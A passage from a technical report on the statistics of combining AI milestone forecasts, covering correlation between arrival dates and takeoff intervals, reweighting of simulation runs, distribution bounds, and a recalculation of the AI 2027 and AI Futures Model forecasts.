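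Correlation can shift the median of a total when the distributions being added are heavily skewed, as both of Lifland's are. In the table for his forecast, the median moves a year and a half between correlations of 0 and 0.5. GAO's guide concludes that correlation matters little around the middle, but that may not carry over to forecasts like his. In GAO's example, a correlation of 0.9 between parts of an aircraft's cost raised the 80th percentile by $24 million but left the 50th almost unchanged, at about $2.61 billion.

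A better-founded value for the correlation comes from estimating how much the interval changes with each year of delay in the milestone. With standard deviations of ten years for the date and three years for the interval, one extra month of interval per year of delay corresponds to a correlation of 0.28.

GAO also describes putting the shared cause into the simulation, which avoids having to choose a correlation. For AI, each run could first decide whether advanced AI is easy or hard to build, with even odds. Suppose that if it is hard, AC arrives on average eight years later and the interval is on average three years longer. Within each case, the date has a standard deviation of three years and the interval two, and they are independent. The variance of the date is then 4² + 3² = 25 and that of the interval 1.5² + 2² = 6.25, while the covariance is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The correlation is therefore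 6 / (5 × 2.5), or 0.48. People can argue more sensibly about whether hard AI would add three years to the interval than about whether a rank correlation is 0.3 or 0.45. But the result can mislead if the simulation leaves out other shared causes, because with difficulty as the only one, the dependence is bound to be positive.

### Reweighting the runs of a model

Each run of a model that simulates AI development produces both an arrival date and an interval. A reader who accepts the modeled relationship between the two but prefers another forecast for the date can reweight the runs. Each run's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the new probability of its arrival date and divided by the old probability. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project did this with his own forecast in August 2026.

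Take four runs that a model treats as equally likely, and a reader who thinks the later ones more probable:

| AC arrives | Interval | Superintelligence | Model's weight | Reader's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2030 | 2 years | 2032 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2034 | 4 years | 2038 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 2040 | 7 years | 2047 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The new weights move the average arrival date by two years, from 2033 to 2035. They move the average date of superintelligence by three years, from 2036.5 to 2039.5, because the later runs also have longer intervals. Adding two years to the model's original superintelligence date would give a date one year too early.

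Reweighting requires the individual runs, and enough of them in the years where the new forecast puts its probability. Suppose a model has 10,000 runs, of which only 100 reach AC in 2027, and a reader gives 2027 a 30% chance. Those 100 runs then get 30% of the total weight. The usual measure of effective sample size is 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to one, and it falls to about 1,050 equally weighted runs. If no run reaches AC in 2027, reweighting cannot give that year any probability.

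Reweighting a model's runs to match a reader's date also assumes that the reader's reasons for that date have no bearing on the interval once the date is given. The model's late runs may be late because computing power grows slowly, which would also lengthen the interval. If the reader instead expects a late AC because companies will struggle to collect the right training data, the model's long intervals may not apply. A new correlation or a new set of conditional answers would then represent the reader's view more accurately than reweighted runs that describe a different future.

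If 2028 passes without AC, the first of the four runs gets a weight of zero. The average AC date among the remaining three is 2034.7, 1.7 years later than before, while the average superintelligence date moves 2.5 years, from 2036.5 to 2039. If 2030 also passes without AC, the average AC date moves another 2.3 years and the average superintelligence date another 3.5. In these runs, each year of delay in AC adds half a year to the interval, so the superintelligence date always moves one and a half times as far as the AC date.

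In general, the later date moves 1 + b times as much as the earlier one. If AC has the same chance of arriving in every year, each year without it postpones its expected date by exactly a year. If the interval also grows by three months for each year of delay (b = 0.25), the expected date of superintelligence slips by a year and three months. With positive dependence, an early AC arrival likewise brings the superintelligence date forward by more than the AC date. When the interval doesn't depend on when AC arrives, both dates move equally. Real forecasters also watch how fast AI is improving, so their revisions won't follow this rule exactly.

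### Converting each forecast before pooling

Suppose one forecaster expects AC in 2029 and superintelligence a year later, and another expects AC in 2045 and superintelligence nine years later. Adding each forecaster's interval to their own AC date gives superintelligence in 2030 and 2054, and a reader who trusts the two equally should give each date a 50% chance.

If the reader pools the forecasts first, the AC date is 2029 or 2045 and the interval is one year or nine. Adding these as though they were independent gives 2030, 2038, 2046 and 2054, each with a 25% chance. Neither forecaster expects superintelligence in 2038 or 2046. Each of those dates combines one forecaster's AC date with the other's interval.

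The average is 2042 either way, so the mistake is easy to overlook. But the standard deviation falls from 12 years to 8.9, and the chance of superintelligence by 2035 falls from 50% to 25%. Pooling first discards who said what, and assuming independence then adds combinations that nobody proposed.

The mixed dates are possible, since the first forecaster could be right about AC and wrong about what follows. A reader who thinks one person knows a great deal about coding and another about the economics of takeoff might take the date from the first and the interval from the second. The reader would need to justify this, though, because the second forecaster estimated nine years after an AC in 2045 and might have given a much shorter interval after one in 2029.

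Converting each person's forecast before pooling requires each person to have answered both questions. Many published aggregates, including the Metaculus pair, don't allow this. For those aggregates, the calculation should at least include a positive correlation between the pooled date and the pooled interval if the people who expect AC early also seem to expect a fast takeoff.

### When nothing is known about the link

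A reader with no view about the dependence can still calculate how much it could matter by running the conversion twice, first pairing the earliest dates with the shortest intervals and then pairing them with the longest. These pairings give the largest and smallest possible variance, respectively.

The variance is highest when longer intervals go with later dates and lowest when they go with earlier dates. A converter can turn any pairing into the fully matched one by repeatedly taking two date-interval pairs and swapping their intervals so that the longer one goes with the later date. Each swap keeps the average the same and never brings the two totals closer together, so the variance rises or stays the same. Swaps in the other direction lower the variance or leave it unchanged until they reach the fully opposed pairing.

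Percentiles behave differently. The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 depends only on how many cases reach it by then, not on how far the others miss. For Lifland's fitted curves, the matched pairing gives 33%, but a different pairing can give more. AC arrives by the end of 2030 in 41% of cases. The new pairing gives these cases the shortest 41% of the intervals and leaves the longer ones for cases that would miss the date anyway. Within the early group, the earliest arrivals get the longest of the short intervals because they have time to spare. Almost every case in the group then reaches superintelligence in time, so the chance is about 41%.

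The general limits follow from simple logic. Pick any date x for AC. If superintelligence arrives by t, then either AC arrived by x or the interval was no longer than t − x, since otherwise the total would be later than t. If both of those things happen, superintelligence certainly arrives by t. With F(x) for the chance of AC by x and G(y) for the chance of an interval no longer than y:

F(x) + G(t − x) − 1 ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ F(x) + G(t − x)

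This holds for every x, so the best limits come from the x that makes the left side largest and the x that makes the right side smallest, with both limits kept between 0% and 100%. Andrey Kolmogorov had asked what the best possible limits were, and G. D. Makarov found them in 1981. Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer derived them again from copulas in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum* (1987) and showed why they can't be improved. Zhang and Richardson corrected some later confusion about when a pairing reaches the limits exactly, which matters mainly for discrete distributions.

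For Lifland's curves, the limits on the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030 are 0% and 41%. The two extreme pairings put the median at mid-2034 and mid-2038, but other pairings could put it anywhere from about mid-2032, which is AC's own median, to 2047. In the three-date example, too, the earliest and latest medians both came from intermediate pairings.

Sometimes the separate distributions for AC and the interval barely limit the probability of superintelligence by a given date. Suppose AC is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the 2030s, and the interval is equally likely to be any length up to ten years. Both independence and the matched pairing give a 50% chance of superintelligence before 2040. In the opposed pairing, superintelligence always arrives at the start of 2040, and a tiny adjustment to that pairing can move nearly all the cases before that date or nearly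 all of them after it. The chance before 2040 can therefore be almost anything from 0% to 100%.

Reaching the limit at each date generally requires a different pairing, so no single forecast could match a curve drawn through all the upper limits. Most of these pairings are also contrived. No argument about AI development implies that the interval should shorten by exactly one month for each month closer AC comes to the end of 2030. The limits are most useful as a warning against claims that two separate forecasts "imply" a particular probability.

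These limits narrow under the weak assumption that an early date and a short interval occur together at least as often as they would if they were independent, wherever one draws the lines for "early" and "short". Lifland's curves give AC a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and the interval a 49% chance of lasting no more than two years. The chance of both is then at least 12% (25% × 49%), and so is the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030. Ruling out negative dependence therefore raises the lower limit from 0% to 12% but leaves the upper limit at 41%.

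When a forecaster gives only a range for the interval, with no probabilities inside it, the dependence usually doesn't change the limits on the resulting probability, as Ferson and colleagues point out. If the interval is between one and five years, superintelligence by the end of 2035 requires AC by the end of 2034, and AC by the end of 2030 guarantees it. On Lifland's curve, the probabilities of AC by those dates are 57% and 41%, so the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2035 is between 41% and 57%, however the AC date and the interval are related.

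Exact limits are much harder to compute for a chain of several intervals. Kreinovich and Ferson show in *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of terms grows. Merging the stages into a single interval before converting avoids this difficulty.

### What to report

GAO expects a cost estimate to come with documentation of its simulation method, distributions and correlations, in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the project to recreate it. A converted AI forecast needs the same documentation, which takes only a paragraph.

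The paragraph should define both milestones, give the date of the original forecast, and say whether that forecast assumes full-speed progress. It should state the arrival and interval distributions, including any probability that either event never happens, and say who supplied each. It should then describe the assumed link between date and interval as a slope, a correlation with its copula, or a list of causes that affect both in the simulation. If the calculation treats them as independent, the paragraph should say so, because that is also an assumption.

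The result should include the chance of the later milestone by a few fixed dates as well as the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, because dependence can change the chance of an early arrival a lot while barely moving the median. Each figure should also be given under at least one other plausible assumption about the dependence. For example, applying a rank correlation of 0.3 and a Gaussian copula to Lifland's December 2025 forecast gives superintelligence a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a median date of early 2037. Correlations from 0 to 0.5 give chances from 20% to 27% and medians from early 2038 to mid-2036. The calculation assumes that superintelligence always follows AC eventually, and that his forecasts of AC's arrival date and of the interval are based on the same assumptions about government intervention.

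If the forecaster ran a simulation, the most useful thing to publish is the list of runs, with the arrival date and interval for each. The list fits in a small file, and anyone who disagrees with the arrival forecast can reweight the runs instead of starting again.

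## How AI 2027 added up its gaps

The AI Futures Project published enough detail on the two forecasts behind *AI 2027* for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. The first, by Lifland and Jurkovic, estimates when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. The second estimates the time from there to superintelligence. Each adds up several uncertain intervals, and together they cover every step of a conversion. On 31 December 2025 the project replaced both with a single model, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later.

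### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The SC forecast uses two methods. Lifland gave more weight to "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with objective scoring. Human experts spent up to eight hours on each task. Lifland and Jurkovic count the benchmark as saturated when an AI averages 1.5, which is roughly what they think the best human would average. The top score at the time was about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but Lifland's own 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

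An AI that saturates RE-Bench still falls short of an SC in seven ways, and the forecasters estimated how long it would take to close each gap. They defined the milestones so that each requires everything in the previous one plus something harder. AI has to reach them in order, so the times can be added. If AI could close several gaps at once, the total would be nearer to the longest gap than to the sum.

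The estimates are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, not calendar months. The table gives Lifland's medians and 80% ranges, along with the medians of Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.

| Gap | What AI has to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
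| Engineering complexity | The same in files totalling half a million lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The projects AI companies actually work on | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times as many agents as engineers, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
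| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |

The median gaps add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch used the same range as Lifland for the RE-Bench date, so its later median for SC (2032, against his 2028) comes from the gaps and any assumptions it made about speed-ups.

A separate small simulation estimates the time-horizon gap. Lifland thought that an AI saturating RE-Bench would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people somewhere between half an hour and 15 hours, and that the milestone requires the same success rate on tasks that take somewhere between 8 and 1,000 hours. The geometric means of those ranges are 2.7 and 89 hours, about five doublings apart. His range for the time per doubling, 0.5 to 18 months, has a geometric mean of three months, so five doublings take 15 months. The simulation, which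 also allows the doubling time to change, gave a median of 18 months.

### Adding the six lognormal gaps

The other six gaps are lognormal, so their means follow from the published ranges. If L and U are the 10th and 90th percentiles:

s = ln(U / L) / 2.56

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

For feedback loops, s is ln(45 / 0.8) / 2.56, or 1.57, and the mean is 6 × 3.44, or 20.7 months. The means of the six gaps, in table order, are 8.0, 20.7, 2.0, 2.8, 21.7 and 13.2 months. They add up to 68 months, while the medians add up to 24.5. The feedback loops gap and the cost and speed gap account for 42 of the 68 months because they have the widest ranges.

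The distribution of the total depends on how the gaps are correlated. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled them with a positive correlation, reasoning that the difficulties of acquiring the different abilities are probably related. A footnote gives the correlation as 0.7, applied through correlated bell curves (a Gaussian copula). The forecast as first posted, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, has the same gaps and gives the same reason for the correlation. The forecasters did not explain why they chose 0.7.

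If the gaps are perfectly positively dependent, their matching percentiles add, so the total has a 10th percentile of 4.3 months, a median of 24.5 months and a 90th percentile of 151 months.

If the gaps are independent, a common shortcut is to add their means and variances and use a lognormal with the same total mean and variance. The six variances add up to about 10,000, so the standard deviation is 100 months. A lognormal with a mean of 68 months and a standard deviation of 100 has a median of 38 months and an 80% range of about 10 to 152 months.

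The shortcut works poorly here. Most of that variance comes from rare cases in which a gap takes decades, and a lognormal can only fit them by spreading out in both directions. It therefore gives a 10% chance to totals under ten months, when the true chance is about 2%. Convolving the six distributions numerically gives a median of about 44 months and a range of about 18 to 135 months.

One way to handle the correlation of 0.7 is to split each gap's uncertainty into a part shared by all six gaps and a part specific to that gap, then average over the shared part. The results are approximate, but the error is much smaller than the differences between the rows.

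| Link between the six gaps | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of 12 months or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 months | 44 months | 135 months | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 6 months | 30 months | 150 months | 23% |
| Perfect positive dependence | 4 months | 24.5 months | 151 months | 30% |

The mean is 68 months in every row. Dependence hardly changes the late end, but it cuts the median by up to nearly half and the 10th percentile by a factor of about four, because the total is short only if all six gaps are short, while one long gap is enough to make it long. If the gaps are independent, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all six fall below their medians and a 47% chance that at least one exceeds its 90th percentile. With perfect dependence, these chances are 50% and 10%.

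At the late end of the forecast, two effects of dependence between the gaps roughly cancel. Long gaps tend to occur together, which makes the longest totals longer, but fewer totals include a long gap.

The choice to correlate the gaps mattered a great deal for a scenario set in 2027. Drawing them independently would have given only about a 3% chance of closing the last six gaps with a year of progress at the 2024 pace, while the chosen correlation gives almost 25%. A positive correlation is sensible, since a method that taught AI to work without feedback would probably help it with large codebases too. The cost estimators' default correlation of 0.3 would give a later median and a much lower chance of early dates from the same published ranges.

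### Whether the starting date moves with the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic describe the correlation as being between the gaps. They do not state whether the RE-Bench date is part of the same draw, but a conversion depends on how the arrival date and the interval are linked.

Lifland's range for RE-Bench saturation runs from 5 to 69 months after April 2025. A lognormal through those points has its median in October 2026 and gives a 24% chance of saturation by the end of 2025. His benchmarks-and-gaps model nevertheless put the 10th percentile for SC itself in December 2025. If the gaps were independent of the saturation date, that result would require AI to have crossed all seven gaps in the last months of 2025 in about four in ten of the cases where RE-Bench saturated that year.

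Even if the seven gaps are perfectly dependent, their combined 10th percentile is about 6 months at the 2024 pace, or three to four calendar months with the model's speed-ups. So if the RE-Bench date were drawn separately from the gaps, the chance of SC by the end of 2025 should have been around 2 or 3%. Including the date in the same 0.7-correlated draw raises that chance to nearly 10%. The forecasters therefore probably drew the date and the gaps together, though this inference rests on approximate arithmetic and only the simulation's code could confirm it.

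The model also links date and interval by slowing progress in later years, whatever values it draws. It halves the growth of computing power from 2029 and halves the human-driven rate of progress if SC has not arrived by about 2028. Suppose the gaps amount to 24 months of progress at the 2024 pace and AI gives no help with research. Crossing them takes 24 calendar months if RE-Bench saturates in January 2026, and 48 if it saturates in January 2030. The calendar interval would therefore be longer after a late start even if the size of the gaps were independent of the RE-Bench date.

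### From months of progress to calendar time

AI that helps with research shortens the gaps. Lifland estimated that an SC would make software research 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. The model raises the speed from its starting value according to the fraction of the total gap that AI has crossed. In the model, half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power, which AI does not speed up.

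The forecasters' own example starts at a speed of 1.1. If u is the fraction of the gap crossed, the speed of software research was meant to be:

v(u) = 1 + 0.1 × 75^u

The 75 is (8.5 − 1) / (1.1 − 1). Overall progress then runs at (1 + v) / 2 times the 2024 pace. Averaging the reciprocal of that rate over the whole gap gives 0.65, so Lifland's 42.5-month gap takes about 28 calendar months.

Because the speed depends on the fraction of the gap crossed, a given speed-up shrinks every total by the same proportion. This narrows the range in months but doesn't change the ratio between its two ends. Uncertainty about the speed-up adds little. If an SC makes research 2.5 times as fast, the calendar time is 81% of the gap, and if it makes research 40 times as fast, the calendar time is 50% of the gap. Those two percentages differ by a factor of 1.6, while the 10th and 90th percentiles of the six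 gaps' total, at a correlation of 0.7, differ by a factor of about 25.

The published simulation had a bug in this step. It grew the whole research speed by a constant factor from 1.1 to 8.5, when only the part above 1 should have grown that way. Halfway across the gap, research therefore ran at 3.06 times the human-only pace instead of the intended 1.87. With the example's numbers, the calendar time was 52% of the gap instead of 65%, so a 42.5-month gap took 22 months. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the mistake in December 2025 and put its effect on the model's median SC date at about nine months. The error is proportional to the gap, so correcting it moves the late end of the forecast far more than the early end. The bug took less than a month off a 6-month gap and about 19 months off a 150-month gap.

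### The May 2025 revisions

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 and credited the changes to suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The benchmarks-and-gaps median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The 10th percentile moved only from December 2025 to February 2026, and the 90th, previously given only as later than 2050, became 2095. The most likely year had been 2027, and after the revision 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely.

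Modeling the diminishing returns to research more carefully was the biggest change and added eight months to the median. Slower growth in the number of researchers added four months, and a new schedule for computing power added two. These changes all make progress harder to sustain, so they lengthen the slow runs but have little time to affect a run that reaches SC within a year.

Two of the changes only replaced fixed values in the original model with ranges. Using a range for the share of progress that comes from software moved the median two months later, and using one for the rate at which doubling times shrink moved it one month later. Lifland warned that the effects, each estimated from 5,000 runs, were not precise to within a month or two, so the one-month shift could be noise.

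In December the forecasters also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable because there is so little evidence. Their "all-things-considered" figures had always reflected such judgment. Lifland's overall median for SC was 2030, two years later than his model's, because he allowed for geopolitics and other factors outside the model.

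### Dividing human research time by a speed-up

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split the interval after SC into three steps: to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is vastly better than the best human researchers, and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI). For each step, they first estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of computers. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the research at each milestone and let the speed rise between milestones.

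If the speed grows exponentially from a to b over a step that would take humans H years, the calendar time is:

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first step, a is 5 and b is 25, so the calendar time is H × 0.0994, the same as if research ran about ten times as fast throughout. The equivalent constant speeds for the other two steps are about 64 and 594 times as fast.

| Step | Human-only time (median and 80% range) | Speed-up at start and end | Published date of arrival if SC comes in March 2027 |
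|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 and 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The formula closely reproduces the published results for the first step. With a 15% chance of no delay, the overall median is the 41st percentile of the remaining cases, or 3.4 years of human research, which becomes four months. The formula gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years, compared with the published 0.95.

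The medians of the other two steps convert to 3.6 and 1.9 months. The three medians add up to nine and a half months, which would put ASI at about the end of 2027. The published median is April 2028, a few months later. When quantities have long upper tails, the median of their sum is usually larger than the sum of their medians.

Most of the spread comes from the last step. Its 80% range for human-only time, divided by 594, runs from a day and a half to about 1,700 years. The upper end is too high to take literally, because the forecast assumes that nobody increases the computing power used for training. That assumption is a fair approximation for a takeoff lasting a few months but plainly wrong for one lasting decades. It makes the late tail longer than the forecasters' views would imply if they had allowed for more chips.

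The first step's range is slightly too narrow for a different reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland built it from four cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR, a 25% chance that it lacks skills that humans would need about two years to train into it without extra computing power, a 30% chance that the training needs much more computing power, and a 30% chance that the missing piece is a scientific discovery. They expected each of the last two cases to take about five years, with a range of 2 to 15. They then replaced this mixture with a single lognormal that has a median of 4 years and a 90th percentile of 10. Without the 15% case, the mixture has the same median but a 90th percentile of nearly 13 years. Using it would raise the 90th percentile of the calendar time from 0.95 years to about 1.2.

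Other forecasters expected the first step to take longer. The combined forecast of four from FutureSearch had a median of 0.55 years, compared with 0.3, and the upper end of its range was 2.1 years, compared with 0.95.

### Moving the interval to a later start

The published takeoff dates all assume that SC arrives in March 2027, the date in the *AI 2027* story. The median interval of 13 months from SC to ASI was estimated for that date. The reasoning behind it depends on the year, so it may not hold for someone who expects SC in March 2032 and adds 13 months to get ASI in April 2033.

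Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss the chance that getting from SC to SAR requires a scientific discovery. They argue that most barriers that would prevent an SAR in 2027 would also prevent an SC in 2027. An SC arriving by then would therefore be evidence that few such barriers exist. An SC arriving in 2032 would be much weaker evidence, because whatever held AI up for the extra five years may hold it up again on the way to an SAR. A forecaster would then need to reconsider both the 30% chance of needing a discovery and the two to fifteen years allowed for it.

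The speed-ups also depend on the year. A fivefold speed-up from an SC reflects how a company in 2027 would divide its computers among experiments and how many human researchers would direct those experiments. By 2032, its stock of chips and the supply of easy algorithmic improvements would probably both have changed.

In Thomas Kwa's test of the later AI Futures model, the interval from full automation of coding to superintelligence grew by about two months for each year of delay. If that rate is used as a rough correction, a five-year delay would lengthen the 13 months between SC and ASI to about 23, and ASI would arrive in February 2034 instead of April 2033.

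The correction also widens the spread of ASI dates. If SC is equally likely to come in March 2027 or March 2032, adding 13 months to both puts the two ASI dates five years apart, with a standard deviation of 30 months. Adding 13 months to the first and 23 to the second puts them five years and ten months apart, with a standard deviation of 35 months. Using the 2027 interval throughout would make the ASI forecast too narrow, and too early when SC comes late.

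The two forecasts also share an input, the amount by which an SC speeds up research. This speed-up affects how quickly AI crosses the last gaps before SC and sets the pace of the first step afterwards. Lifland estimates it at 8.5 in the SC forecast, and the takeoff forecast uses an estimate of 5. Drawing a date from one forecast and an interval from the other independently loses the positive dependence that the shared speed-up creates.

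The takeoff forecast is best suited to the question it was written for, the chance of superintelligence in the late 2020s. Superintelligence by the end of 2028 requires SC by then, so the relevant SC dates are all within two years of March 2027, and the published interval needs little adjustment for them. For SC in the 2030s, the forecast supplies one of the conditional estimates a conversion needs, and a forecaster would have to make the others.

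## How later models and forecasters join date and interval

The model that replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts in December 2025 simulates AI progress from the present to superintelligence, so there is no need to add an interval to a date. Few other forecasts do this. Some cover only part of that progress, and others give the date and the interval as answers to separate questions. Even forecasters who start from a full simulation often adjust its dates and intervals separately, which can remove the link between them.

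### One run, two dates

Each run of the AI Futures Model draws a value for every setting (METR counted 33). The run then tracks effective compute, the amount of computation that goes into training the best AI, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. More effective compute gives more capable AI, which does more of the coding, and this speeds up research and raises effective compute further. The AI company's stock of computers and its research staff also grow, on paths the modellers projected in advance.

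The AI Futures Project divides each run of its model into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder (AC), when effective compute reaches the level that AC requires. In the December version, the modellers set that level by extending METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can finish.

In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers at choosing experiments. How long this stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI is at choosing experiments when coding is automated, and how fast it improves. The third stage begins when human researchers are obsolete. In some runs superintelligence follows within months, while in others the self-improvement stalls and the company has to wait for more computers.

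The same formulas apply in all three stages, and a run keeps its settings and its computers when it passes AC. A run that reaches AC in 2035 therefore starts its takeoff with the computers of 2035, whereas the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast assumed the computers of March 2027 whatever the arrival date. The interval is the difference between two dates in the same run, so the modellers did not have to choose a correlation between date and interval. They did choose correlations between some of the settings, and these account for part of the positive dependence between date and interval in the model.

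In August 2026 the group changed how it sets the level for AC. It now also uses the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 at AC, with (uplift − 1) doubling every five months. At that rate, (uplift − 1) would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

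The full model runs the forecast separately with uplift, revenue and task length, then mixes the results using weights that each author chose. If the mixing keeps whole runs together, each AC date stays paired with its own interval. Mixing only the AC dates would break this pairing, but it would do little harm here because the three methods gave similar dates.

Another August change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A company benefits from a better algorithm only after training a new AI with it, and the model now simulates that training. Fast takeoffs occur more often in runs where the milestone arrives early, so the change probably weakens the link between early arrival and short intervals a little. Rerunning the old and new versions and comparing their correlations would test this.

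### Separate adjustments

The forecasters don't fully trust the model, so they adjust its output. In December 2025, both Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the date and the interval separately.

Lifland moved the model's median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. For the interval from AC to superintelligence, he raised the chance of less than one year from 26% to 30%, and the chance of less than three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model does not include AI speeding up chip production.

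Both sets of changes are reasonable, but they don't determine which new interval goes with which new date. Lifland's reasons are relevant to that pairing. A data shortage that delays AC could also slow the research after it, which would strengthen positive dependence. Faster chip production matters most for late arrivals, so allowing for it would weaken the dependence.

A reader with the list of runs could apply Lifland's numbers and keep the model's pairing of dates and intervals by replacing each run's AC date and interval with the values at the same percentiles of Lifland's distributions. Both distributions would change, but each run would keep its rank for date and its rank for interval. For example, a run might reach AC at the model's median date, late 2030, and superintelligence three years later. Three years is at the 43rd percentile of the model's intervals, and the 43rd percentile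 of the lognormal fitted to Lifland's figures is about 20 months. The converted run would reach AC in mid-2032 and superintelligence in early 2034, which moves AC a year and a half later but superintelligence only a few months.

This assumes that Lifland accepts the model's dependence, which he has not said. It is still a better default than independence for someone converting his forecast, because his figures for the three milestones suggest some positive dependence.

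Kokotajlo kept the model's median for AC but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. For takeoff, he moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end and published a distribution that he had "just eyeballed". A single distribution of takeoff lengths cannot represent his suspicion that late takeoffs might be extremely fast. He would have needed separate distributions for an early AC and a late AC.

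In August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo each published distributions for the arrival dates of AC, TED-AI (AI that matches top human experts) and superintelligence. Readers therefore don't have to convert one date into another, but the separate distributions don't determine the interval between milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to AC in 2028 or 2030 and even odds to superintelligence in 2031 or 2033. The interval could be three years in either case, or it could be five years if AC arrives in 2028 and one year if it arrives in 2030.

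The averages still give the average interval. If a forecaster also publishes the distribution of the interval itself, the three standard deviations give the correlation:

ρ = (σT² − σX² − σD²) / (2σXσD)

Here σX is the standard deviation of the AC date, σD that of the interval and σT that of the superintelligence date. With values of 10, 3 and 11.8 years, the correlation between the AC date and the interval is 0.5. For forecasts with tails like Lifland's, it is safer to compare percentiles.

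### Halstead's caps, floors and weights

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, changed the runs themselves. His forecast covered the interval from AC to TED-AI, so it does not extend to superintelligence.

He first shortened the long takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip production. For each run he drew a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, all equally likely, and moved TED-AI earlier if the takeoff exceeded it. He then lengthened some of the short takeoffs to allow for delays the model might have missed. Each run had a 25% chance of being given a minimum takeoff of six months. The table shows what these two rules do to takeoffs of different lengths.

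| Takeoff in the original run | Average after Halstead's rules | Chance that it still exceeds five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | just under 4 months | 0% |
| 3 years | 2.75 years | 0% |
| 8 years | 5.75 years | 50% |
| 20 years | 9.25 years | 50% |

The rules don't depend on when AC arrives, but they affect early and late runs differently. The floor applies only to very short takeoffs, which are more common in early runs, and the caps apply only to long ones, which are more common in late runs. The rules therefore weaken the positive dependence between arrival date and takeoff length without removing it. This correction is sensible if the model's late takeoffs are long mainly because it leaves out chip production.

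Halstead then reweighted the runs to match his own distribution for AC. The model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. As a result, runs in which AC arrives before 2030 lose about a seventh of their total weight, those in which it arrives from 2030 to 2034 keep theirs, and the total weight of runs with later arrivals nearly doubles.

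This changes the intervals too. Suppose the average takeoff is 1 year in the early group, 2.5 in the middle group and 6 in the late group. The overall average rises from about 1.8 years to 2.3, even though no individual takeoff has changed. Lifland's separate adjustments would not include this effect unless he allowed for it by judgment.

As with any reweighting, whether the intervals are right depends on why the dates are later. One of Halstead's reasons was that making AI reliable and trustworthy enough to replace engineers could become the bottleneck. That problem could also slow research after AC, so the reweighted runs may have the wrong intervals for his view.

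He also mentioned unpublished test results suggesting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chooses experiments about as well as human experts, at least on tasks whose answers can be checked. He took this as a sign that AC is closer. In the model, good judgment about experiments at AC also shortens the second stage, so the same evidence should change the forecasts of both the date and the interval.

Halstead's forecast is the easiest of the August forecasts to reproduce, because he described every step and anyone with the runs could repeat them. Like the others, it assumes full-speed progress.

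### Davidson's simulation and its tables

Davidson (2023) simulated date and interval together before the AI Futures Model existed. Each run of the model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* produced both the year when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the year when it could readily automate 100%. This is the full report behind the takeoff probabilities for two levels of AGI difficulty.

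Davidson correlated the model's inputs. In the version that Open Philanthropy published, the growth rates of investment in different areas of AI were strongly correlated. The computation needed to train AGI had a medium correlation with the "effective FLOP gap", which is how many times more effective compute AGI needs than an AI that can do 20% of tasks. Another medium correlation made investment grow faster when AGI was easier to build. Davidson thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would make the extreme outcomes too extreme. He also confined most inputs to a fixed range, which would have the opposite effect.

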